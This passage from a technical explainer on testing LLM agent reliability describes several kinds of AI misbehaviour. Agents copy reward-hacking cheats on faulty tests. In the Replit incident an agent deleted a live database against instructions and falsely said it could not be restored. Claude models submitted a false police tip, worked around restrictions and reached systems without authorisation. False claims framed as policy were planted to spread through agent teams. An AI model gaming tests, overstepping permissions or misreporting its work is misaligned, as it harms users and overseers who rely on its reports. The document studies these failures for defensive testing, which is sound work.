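4. The harness repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

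If each answer is correct with probability p, the votes are independent, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing the puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. If each answer is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing it, and a lead of four gives 99%. Each vote added to the required lead allows a chain about 99 times as long with the same chance of success, so the number of answers needed per step rises very slowly as the chain gets longer. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which made mistakes on roughly 0.2% of moves. With a lead of three, the system completed every move correctly.

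The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The designers knew in advance how to divide it into steps and supplied the rule for choosing each move. Each call gives the model everything it needs in a short input, so a long history or an earlier mistake can't mislead it. Each step has one correct answer, so ordinary code can compare answers exactly. A wrong vote doesn't move a real disk, so the system can discard it without harm.

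As with the shop's planners, voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the votes share. If one step in 100,000 is a step the model gets wrong more often than right, the puzzle contains about ten such steps, and requiring a larger voting lead makes failure more certain. Discarding suspect answers helps only when mistakes look different from correct answers.

The method also leaves the planning to people. A short conventional program can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the result shows that a language model can carry out a known procedure reliably, but not that it can find one. The shop knows the procedure for the month-end task, so the harness can make a separate call for each refund and ordinary code can do the addition. But if the total does not match the statement and the agent has to find out why, nobody can list the steps in advance. Two good investigators might also choose different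 next steps, which would split the vote.

### Testing a long task

A test that records only whether each run succeeded cannot supply the numbers in the corrected formula. A successful run may have contained no errors, or it may have contained five that the agent repaired. The shop could test its month-end task as follows:

1. Run the whole task many times, using several different months, and have code compare the running total with the correct one after every refund. This gives the error rate at each step.
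2. Include shorter versions that begin with the same refunds, as Zhao did, to see whether early steps get harder when the task is longer.
3. Insert a wrong total into the agent's own work at a chosen step, such as the 10th, 50th or 90th, and let the run continue.
4. Record separately whether the agent or its checker notices the error, how many steps that takes, and whether the final total is correct.
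5. Count how often the agent "repairs" a total that was already right.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) calculates the failure rate at each step using survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The rate is the share of runs that fail at that step, out of those that had not failed earlier. Runs that reach the end without failing still count at every step they completed.

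Testers need to insert errors because natural ones are rare. At an error rate of 1%, 100 full runs contain 10,000 steps but only about 100 errors, and those may be concentrated in a few months or at the end of the task. By inserting errors, the tester can collect as many cases as needed at each position. The inserted errors should resemble those from real runs, since an agent is more likely to notice a total of €6 million than one that is €6 too high. The tester also needs control runs, as in the MCP-Injector experiment. Here, the control runs contain edits that leave the total correct.

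The results will still be imprecise. If the agent detects and repairs 90 of 100 inserted errors, its true repair rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. With an error rate of 1%, the formula then predicts that between 84% and 95% of month-end runs will succeed.

The tester can compare this prediction with the share of ordinary runs that succeed. If only 70% succeed, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the step records may show which. If failures are concentrated in certain months, the shop needs to find out what makes those months hard, because running them again may not help. If failures become more common towards the end of every month, the shop can split the task into shorter ones. If failures follow errors that the agent had already repaired, the harness can restart from a verified total after each repair.

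## How errors spread or die out between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent's mistake can become another's input. Suppose the shop divides its refund work among five agents: one reads the customer's message, one looks up the order, one finds the policy, one writes the plan and one checks it. If the second agent records the kettle's price as €600 instead of €60, the later agents may notice that few kettles cost that much, or they may use the figure in their own work. A cascade occurs when other components take up an error and pass it on.

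### An infection model

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim much as epidemiologists treat a disease. The agents work in rounds. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. It also drops the claim with probability δ, whether because it checks a source, corrects itself or forgets. If s_i(t) is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

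s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β s_j(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already holds the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that agent i does not yet hold the claim but picks it up from at least one of those agents.

While few agents hold the claim, their number multiplies by roughly 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the network's spectral radius. The claim therefore spreads at first if βρ is greater than δ.

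The spectral radius of a network is the average factor by which the number of routes a message could take grows with each extra step, in the long run. It equals the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. If five agents all read each other, every route can continue to four other agents, so the radius is 4. If four workers communicate only through a coordinator, the number of routes multiplies by four on the way out and by one on the way back. It therefore quadruples every two steps, which is an average doubling per step, so the radius is 2.

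For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. That makes βρ equal to 1.48, about 60 times δ. Starting from one agent that holds the claim, the full equation gives these numbers:

| Round | Expected number of agents holding the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.6 |

Growth slows because most agents have already accepted the error. Better correction alone could not bring this group below the threshold, since δ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The agents would also have to become less likely to repeat what they read.

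### A chain has a radius of zero

Now suppose each of the five agents reads only the output of the one before it. No route is longer than four steps, so the spectral radius ρ is zero. βρ is then zero however readily the agents repeat the claim, and the criterion predicts no growth.

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005 for a five-agent chain. After five rounds, an average of 92% of the agents held the claim.

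The criterion fails here because it describes the outcome after indefinitely many rounds. Agents in a chain never pass the claim back to earlier agents, so it would eventually fade. But with δ at 0.005, it would take about 138 rounds for half the agents to drop it, and the runs lasted five. The same problem affects any workflow in which information only moves forward, however many connections it has.

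For a chain, it is more useful to multiply the probabilities of the handoffs. If each of four handoffs has one chance to pass on the claim, with probability 0.92, the claim has a 72% chance of reaching the last agent, which, in the shop, approves the payment.

Xie and colleagues do not discuss the zero radius, and they report how far βρ exceeds δ only for a network with a coordinator and a fully connected one. They call the criterion a theoretical heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. It can mislead even for the networks they report. In a fully connected group built with AutoGen, a toolkit for agent teams, a defence reduced the final share of agents holding the claim from 76% to 17%, but the criterion still predicted growth because δ was estimated at zero and any positive βρ exceeds zero. A tester would learn more by running the full equation for as many rounds as the real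 task takes.

The estimates are also shaky. For the five-agent networks, the "claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if it repeated the codeword. A codeword isn't false, so the agents had no reason to correct it, and the low values of δ are weak evidence of how agents treat mistakes. Each estimate also came from fitting two numbers to only four points on a curve. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to records of real attacks, the average squared error was 0.029, compared with less than 0.005 for the codewords.

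### Where the claim enters and how it is worded

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful claim, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions. They tried this in six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some groups included a reviewer.

In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a claim planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. If one of the shop's agents assigns work to all the others, errors in that agent deserve the most testing.

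The wording of a false claim also affected whether it spread. When Xie and colleagues inserted a claim into a message without any framing, it seldom reached the final output. When they presented it as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final output in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. β therefore depends on the message as well as the group of agents, and a tester who plants only errors without framing will underestimate it.

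Xie and colleagues' defence is a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed claims, and returns any that contradict the record to the sender with the evidence. Depending on how much it checked, it kept the planted claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs. Asking agents to reread their own messages kept it out in 32%. When they left the checks on but turned off the blocking, the claim stayed out in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence. The strictest version used 4.5 times as many tokens per successful run as rereading did.

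### Predicting spread from individual agents

The infection model gives every agent the same β, although a careful checker and a careless summariser will respond differently to the same error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately with a method they call REPA:

1. Run the same task with and without a planted error.
2. Have a language model score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.
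3. Estimate from many such pairs how strongly each agent's sources affect its input, and how strongly its input affects its output.
4. Multiply these strengths along each route through the workflow, then add the routes together.

Suppose a wrong price affects the shop's plan with strength 0.8, and the plan affects the checker's verdict with strength 0.5. The checker also reads the price, which affects its verdict directly with strength 0.3. The predicted effect of the price on the verdict is the effect through the plan plus the direct effect, or 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7. The sum is finite because every run ends after a finite number of steps.

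Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six workflows, on questions that require facts from several documents. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly an error affected the final output and compared the predicted ranking with the actual one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the final effect from the initial error, ignoring the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

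REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the regression. The shop could use it to decide which of two workflows is more vulnerable, but not to estimate how many refunds would go wrong, especially since REPA predicts changes in text rather than failed tasks. The scores also depend on the language model that assigns them. Yu and colleagues checked that model against others, but they note that this does not validate the earlier scores behind the main predictions.

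In the same experiments, an error did more harm when more agents saw it at the start. When the error was in the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents that still have the correct information can outweigh or correct the one that does not.

### A chain that reduced errors

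Passing an answer from agent to agent can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote in turn about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later model received the question and all the earlier answers, and wrote an updated one. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which was higher when its claims had less support. Across 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

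Some of this fall comes from the choice of models. According to the published averages, GPT-5.3 always answered first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always answered last, so a difference between the two models could look like an effect of the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, worse than LLaMA's but better than the 0.422 GPT-5.3 scored when it answered first, so reading earlier answers does seem to have helped.

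The improvement came with a drop in factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of the claims and made another 19% less wrong, but they also deleted 11% and turned 4% from right to wrong or removed them needlessly. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score even if the claim was true.

These results are compatible with the cascades that Xie and colleagues observed, because the two studies involved different kinds of error. The models had learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later model could recognise a mistake on its own, but no model could know from its training whether a company had changed its data source. The studies also counted different things. A chain can lower the average number of errors and still carry a particular falsehood to the end. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains,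 21% of the claims were errors that passed unchanged from one agent to the next.

The shop's agents can check a date for themselves but may have nothing to compare a wrong price with. A tester should plant both kinds of error and report the results separately, since an average would depend mostly on how many of each the tester included.

### Two studies of structure

If correcting an error requires something to compare it with, the arrangement of the agents should matter. Two studies tested this and seem to disagree about which arrangement is best. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in each group produce errors. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the agents unchanged and damaged the messages between them, in more than 29,000 runs.

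| Structure | Huang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or sequential | Each agent passes its work to the next; performance fell by 23.7% | A planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker in a row; 3.3% of runs with faults succeeded |
| Flat | Agents all talk to each other; performance fell by 10.5% | The same row, plus a direct line from the worker to the decision-maker; 53.0% succeeded |
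| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent compares the work of several others; performance fell by 5.5% | A supervisor relies on one worker; 3.2% succeeded |

The two studies disagree mostly about what to call the structures. In both, the best structure gave the deciding agent more than one version of the information. Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of their hierarchical systems to a judge or similar agent that sees several answers to the same sub-task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the supervisor agent has only one worker, so it has nothing to compare that worker's evidence with, while the flat workflow delivers the evidence by two routes.

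A second route helps only if the fault is limited to the first. When Zhou and colleagues removed the message that carried the worker's evidence to the next agent, the flat workflow succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than either of the others. When they removed an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the difference was less than one point, because the evidence was then missing from both routes. The 53.0% therefore depends heavily on the choice of faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where only the flat workflow has a spare route. With more faults early in the task, its advantage would have been smaller.

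An agent that can fetch lost information again does not need a second route for receiving it. In tasks on an administration website, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs of the sequential and hierarchical workflows that had lost a tool result partway through. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs, in which the agents received no further table, all failed. By comparison, switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs across the study, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19% to 27%.

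Huang and colleagues' ranking is less certain than their figures suggest. They tested only two systems of each type, which also differed in their prompts and number of agents, and they used the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The task also made a large difference, with performance falling by 22.6% in programming, where one wrong line can break the program, but by only 4.7% in translation. In the two more vulnerable systems they tried to repair, telling agents to challenge each other and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

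### Failures that nobody notices

Among the 8,335 failed runs for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. No failures were silent when the message carrying the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, but 76.2% were when it arrived with some of its contents missing. Some of these runs may have done little harm, because Zhou and colleagues could count a run as failed when the delivered evidence did not support its answer, even if the answer was correct, as it was in one example.

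The second route did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the sequential workflow's runs and 16.6% of the flat workflow's. The flat workflow avoided so many visible failures that silent ones made up about half of those remaining. An operator who switched to it and watched only the error log would see a large improvement but could miss most of what was still going wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then added a check for incomplete or inconsistent evidence, with an instruction to fetch it again. In the sequential workflow, this check and protection against lost and repeated messages raised successes from 0 to 18 out of 18 when only the first delivery was corrupt. When the same fault also corrupted the new deliveries, there were no successes. Sending another copy of the corrupt evidence did not help either.

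### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviors from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. Of the GPT-5.6-luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

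Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two open models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The record could have this effect by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it, and Vaid found evidence for both. With an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when the instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions didn't say this. But agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, so catching a cheat doesn't always stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. In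 one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, but not which code had been accepted. One agent in each network was told to cheat. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, too few to account directly for all the early cheating. Some agents probably started cheating after seeing honest code fail, as 14% did in a separate experiment where six honest teammates had failed.

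Vaid's results also cast doubt on the infection model's assumption that each source has its own independent chance of passing something on. GPT-5.6-terra cheated in 17% of cases with no accepted cheat in view and 58% with one. If each example acted independently, three examples would raise the rate to 89%, but the measured rate was 68%. One example seems to be enough in some cases, while several are not enough in others. If so, the infection model would overestimate how far something spreads in a group where everyone reads everyone else.

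Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

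Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that honest work could not pass, so the results do not show how often such cascades begin in ordinary use. Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents by way of a message board. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they learned from each other.

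Vaid recommends that developers test models while they can see other agents' graded work. Suppose the shop's payment tool requires a photograph of the damage, and one agent attaches a blank image instead. If the shared log marks that refund as accepted, other agents may start doing the same. A tester who runs each agent alone with an empty log would miss this. The tester could instead put one such refund in the log and count how many agents copy it and how many report that the tool accepts blank images.

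## Hazard analysis for failures that combine

A refund request with a blank photograph costs the shop little if an employee checks every large refund before it is paid. It becomes expensive if that employee has started approving everything. A tester who examines the two problems separately may see no danger in either.

Hazard analysis is the search for hazards before they occur. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, whether or not any component is broken. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count hazard analysis among the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They write that accidents of modern aircraft have always come from faults in the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, never from a failure to build what the requirements specified. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight software had not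 dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the aircraft's fatal crashes.

One hazard of the refund agent is that it could pay more than €500 to the wrong person. Suppose the shop pays some refunds to bank accounts because the customers' cards have expired. The planner names the account, and the checker compares it with the customer's record in the database. A member of staff, who can see the same record, has to approve every refund above €500.

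### Going through the parts one by one

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military has used since the late 1940s, examines one component at a time. The analyst lists the ways the component can fail and works out the effect of each failure, usually assuming that everything else works.

| Component | Failure | Effect if everything else works |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Returns another person's account | The wrong person gets the money, because the planner, the checker and the staff member all rely on that record |
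| Planner | Names the wrong account | The checker rejects the plan |
| Checker | Approves every plan | None, because the plan is correct |
| Staff member | Approves without looking | None, because the plan is correct |

The first row is a useful discovery because that fault alone is enough to cause the harm. The other three failures look harmless in the table, but if they happen together, the money goes to the wrong person. The analyst could examine combinations too, but a system with 50 possible failures has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

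Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A ruinous payment that scores 9 × 2 × 3 gets the same 54 as a frequent nuisance that scores 2 × 9 × 3. The checker's failure would get a low score because its effect in the table is "none".

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a version for AI that also covers failures in the organisation around the software, such as unclear rules about when to involve a human, and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept whatever a machine proposes. With this version, the list of failures would at least include the inattentive staff member. But Shah and colleagues found that failures in agent projects rarely stay within one component, so a list of components is only a starting point.

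### Working back from the harm

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a harm and branches down to the events that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

For the payment to the wrong person, the tree might contain five events:

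- A: the database holds another person's account.
- B: the planner copies the account number wrongly.
- C: the planner takes an account number from a fraudster's message.
- D: the checker misses a wrong account.
- E: the staff member approves without looking.

The harm requires a plan with the wrong account, an approval by the checker and an approval by the staff member:

(A or B or C) and (A or D) and (A or E)

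A appears in all three brackets because a wrong record also misleads the checker and the staff member. The expression simplifies to

A or (B and D and E) or (C and D and E)

The smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the failure, called minimal cut sets, are therefore {A}, {B, D, E} and {C, D, E}. The first is the single fault that FMEA found, and the other two are combinations that it missed.

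A fault tree can also give a probability. Suppose A occurs in one large refund in 100,000, B in 0.5%, C in 0.1%, D in 5% of plans with a wrong account, and E in 20% of approvals. If the events are independent, the three sets contribute about 1, 5 and 1 wrong payments per 100,000 large refunds, or 7 in total. But a fraudster will write a message that also convinces the checker and the staff member. If each accepts half of such plans, the last set contributes 25 instead of 1, and the total rises to 31. As with redundant planners, multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the failures have no common cause.

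The shop could have the checker compare the account with the bank's own record of the account holder's name. A would then cause harm only together with D, and its contribution would fall to one wrong payment in two million.

The tree contains only the events the analyst thought of. It also treats each event as either happening or not, which makes it awkward for timing problems.

### Unsafe instructions and missing feedback

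Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 versions of one program with John Knight, later developed a method at MIT that does not start from broken parts. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an agent, gives instructions to a process and receives feedback about its state. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which the shop could apply as follows:

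1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. Here, the payment tool must never send more than €500 to anyone except the customer entitled to it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who instructs whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each instruction and look for situations in which it would create a hazard.
4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, including through missing or false feedback.

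The third stage has a fixed checklist. For the staff member's approval, it might produce this table:

| Situation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Not given | A customer entitled to a refund goes unpaid, which is a different loss |
| Given when it is unsafe | The staff member approves a payment to a stranger's account |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The staff member approves the plan before the planner has finished changing it |
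| In force for the wrong length of time | The approval remains valid for a week, during which the account on record changes |

The last row leads to a failure in which no component breaks. On Monday, a staff member approves a €900 refund for a coffee machine to "the account on record". On Tuesday, the customer's flatmate, who uses the same login, changes that account to collect a refund for another order. On Wednesday, the payment tool looks up the account on record and pays the flatmate. The database, planner, checker and payment tool all worked as documented. An FMEA has no obvious row for this failure because the fault lies in what the approval covers. The fix is to tie each approval to one amount and one account, and to cancel it if either changes.

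In the fourth stage, analysts would ask why a careful person might approve a payment to a stranger. Perhaps the approval screen shows the planner's summary, "account verified", but not the account holder's name. The staff member is then acting sensibly on false feedback, so a reminder to be more careful would not help.

STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 instructions can produce 80 unsafe instructions and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. Mylius points out that a team can start with the worst losses and still benefit from a modest effort.

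### From the analysis to tests

Each row of an FMEA can become a fault injection test with one broken component. For the first row, the tester puts another person's account in the database and checks whether anything stops the payment.

Testers can use a minimal cut set to design a more demanding series of tests. For {B, D, E}, the tester breaks two of the three protections at a time and leaves the third working. In one test, the planner names a wrong account and the checker approves everything, so only the staff member can stop the payment. If real staff miss half of these plans when they are mixed with ordinary work, the 20% used in the calculation was too optimistic. The tester should also break all three protections at once, in a copy of the system that moves no real money. If the payment still does not go through, the tree omits a protection or is wrong in some other way.

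A tester can turn an unsafe instruction into a test of the constraint that should prevent it. For example, the tester approves a refund, changes the account on record and checks that the payment tool blocks the payment. This test uses two ordinary events in an unusual order, so the tester doesn't have to inject a fault.

### Covering every pair

The analyst may still overlook a combination, so testers also use combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few conditions at a time without running every combination of all of them.

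The case for testing small combinations of conditions rests largely on *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which examined reported failures of medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. Depending on the system, 70% to 97% of the failures needed at most two conditions, 89% to 99% needed at most three, and none needed more than six.

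Suppose the shop picks ten conditions with three settings each. For example, the amount may be small, just under €500 or large, and the database reply may be correct, out of date or missing. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete combinations. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with nine combinations of settings, so there are 405 pairs of settings to cover. Each test covers 45 of these, and a well-chosen set of 14 tests covers them all. Covering all 3,240 triples takes a few dozen tests. Because a model's output varies, the shop might run each test 20 times. Covering the pairs would then take 280 runs, compared with about 1.2 million for every complete combination.

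The same idea helps with the search for three-fault combinations. If any of twelve tool faults can occur at each of ten calls, there are 207,360 such combinations, but 2,197 runs can cover them all because each run has faults in most of its calls. However, an early fault may make the agent give up before it meets the later ones. The tester therefore has to record which faults reached the agent and rerun the combinations that never took effect, using fewer faults per run.

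### Free text has no settings

The 2004 finding probably does not carry over to free text. A conventional program branches on conditions that a programmer wrote, and few branches depend on many conditions at once. A language model's response may depend on any word in a message and on the order of the words, so there is no natural list of conditions to count. An adversarial message may work only when a dozen features occur together, and changing one word may make it fail.

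A tester can classify messages by language, length and whether the customer pasted in an old email. A set of tests can then cover every pair of values, but each test uses only one of an enormous number of possible wordings. Even if that wording causes no trouble, another in the same category might. It makes sense to use combinatorial tests for the structured conditions, try several wordings in each category, and use an adversarial search to look for the worst wording.

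A researcher could use Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's approach to find out whether agent failures usually need only a few conditions. They would collect real failures, reset each failure's conditions to normal one at a time, and see which changes make it disappear. Each version would need many runs, because a failure that occurs in a third of runs can seem to disappear by chance.

### Hazard analyses of AI agents

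Mylius applied STPA to a proposed set of safeguards for an AI agent that works inside an AI company, and found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. The safeguards existed only as a published sketch, so Mylius had no operating record to compare the results with.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards included an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. Each hazard led to a safety constraint, and a specific part of the code enforces each of the resulting principles. This makes the analysis easy to test. For example, a tester can try to send a report with an unresolved error and see whether the code blocks it.

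Language models may also reduce the effort this analysis takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) analysed a system in which language models call other software, and found that models were effective at working through the checklist of unsafe instructions. But a model may overlook the same problems as the agent it analyses, so a person needs to review its list.

Two other groups adapted risk analysis to agents without using STPA. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. In one of their six failure modes, an agent makes a wrong assumption about what another agent knows. In the shop, the planner might leave the account for the checker to verify, while the checker assumes that the planner has already verified it. They recommend testing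 in stages, with the possible damage increasing gradually.

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, work out the risk of a whole system from the risks of its components, allowing for knock-on effects. They had other AI agents attack a research assistant made by NVIDIA in an isolated environment, and released the records of 10,796 runs. Mylius is sceptical of analysing complex systems by splitting them into components, because some properties appear only when the components interact. Running the complete assistant answers that objection only for the interactions that the attacks provoked.

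These studies show that the methods can produce long, plausible lists of hazards for agents. Better evidence would come from listing hazards before deploying an agent, then checking which of its failures were on the list. No one seems to have published such a comparison for an AI agent. The nearest result that Mylius cites is a Google pilot study on the reliability of conventional services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, although people who already know about an incident may find its causes easier to recognise.

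### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission. By his account and Replit's response, the loss depended on several conditions:

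1. The agent worked on the live database, with no separate copy for development.
2. It had permission to run commands that erase data.
3. The ban on changes was only an instruction in the conversation, and no code enforced it.
4. The agent ran a destructive command, apparently after a query returned no data.
5. Nobody had to confirm the command.

In a fault tree, these conditions would sit under one AND gate, so removing any one of them would have saved the data. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its behaviour. Replit could change the other four conditions without understanding the model. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

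The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried and got the data back. In STPA terms, the person in control received false feedback from the component that had caused the damage. The refund agent would have the same weakness if staff had to ask the planner whether they could still cancel a payment.

A simple FMEA would probably have caught this hazard, since "the agent runs a command that erases data" is an obvious failure to list. The incident is therefore better evidence for doing some hazard analysis than for choosing a particular method.

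### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The details come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length.

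| Condition | What could have prevented or limited the harm |
|---|---|
| A test had the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected live webpages | Copies of webpages with no connection to the real sites |
| One page was about a murder and had a police tip form | A list of permitted sites |
| The instructions ruled out logging in, purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms | A rule that allowed only reading |
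| The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description, and submitted the form | Code that blocked the submission |
| Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later | An alert for every form that a model submits |

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This protection, which was outside Anthropic's control, kept the damage small.

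This failure could happen with every component in the chain working. The form accepted text, and the model kept to the listed prohibitions. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view may change. The fault lay in the list of prohibitions, which omitted a dangerous action. In STPA, analysts ask when an instruction would be unsafe. An analyst who asked this about "submit this form" would probably have thought of forms that reach emergency services or the police.

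Most of the other cases followed a different pattern, which Anthropic calls persistence. The model could not complete a task as given, and it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The harm occurred only because there was both an obstacle and a way past it, such as an access token that a website had left exposed. A test in which every task can be completed within the rules will never produce this behaviour. The tester has to set a task that can only be completed by breaking a rule, make that violation possible in an isolated environment, and count how often the agent stops and reports the problem.

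Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Analysts therefore cannot assign probabilities to the links in these chains. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes a condition that the evaluation cases shared. It has also built tools that blocked every case it described, but the next case may differ.

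False information played a larger part in four more serious incidents, which Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, which is standard in such tests. That is reasonable in a sealed simulation, but the configuration mistake would have mattered less with the safeguards on. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because it left out some runs that had internet access.

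### Accidents that nobody foresees

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people analyse them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device adds new interactions.

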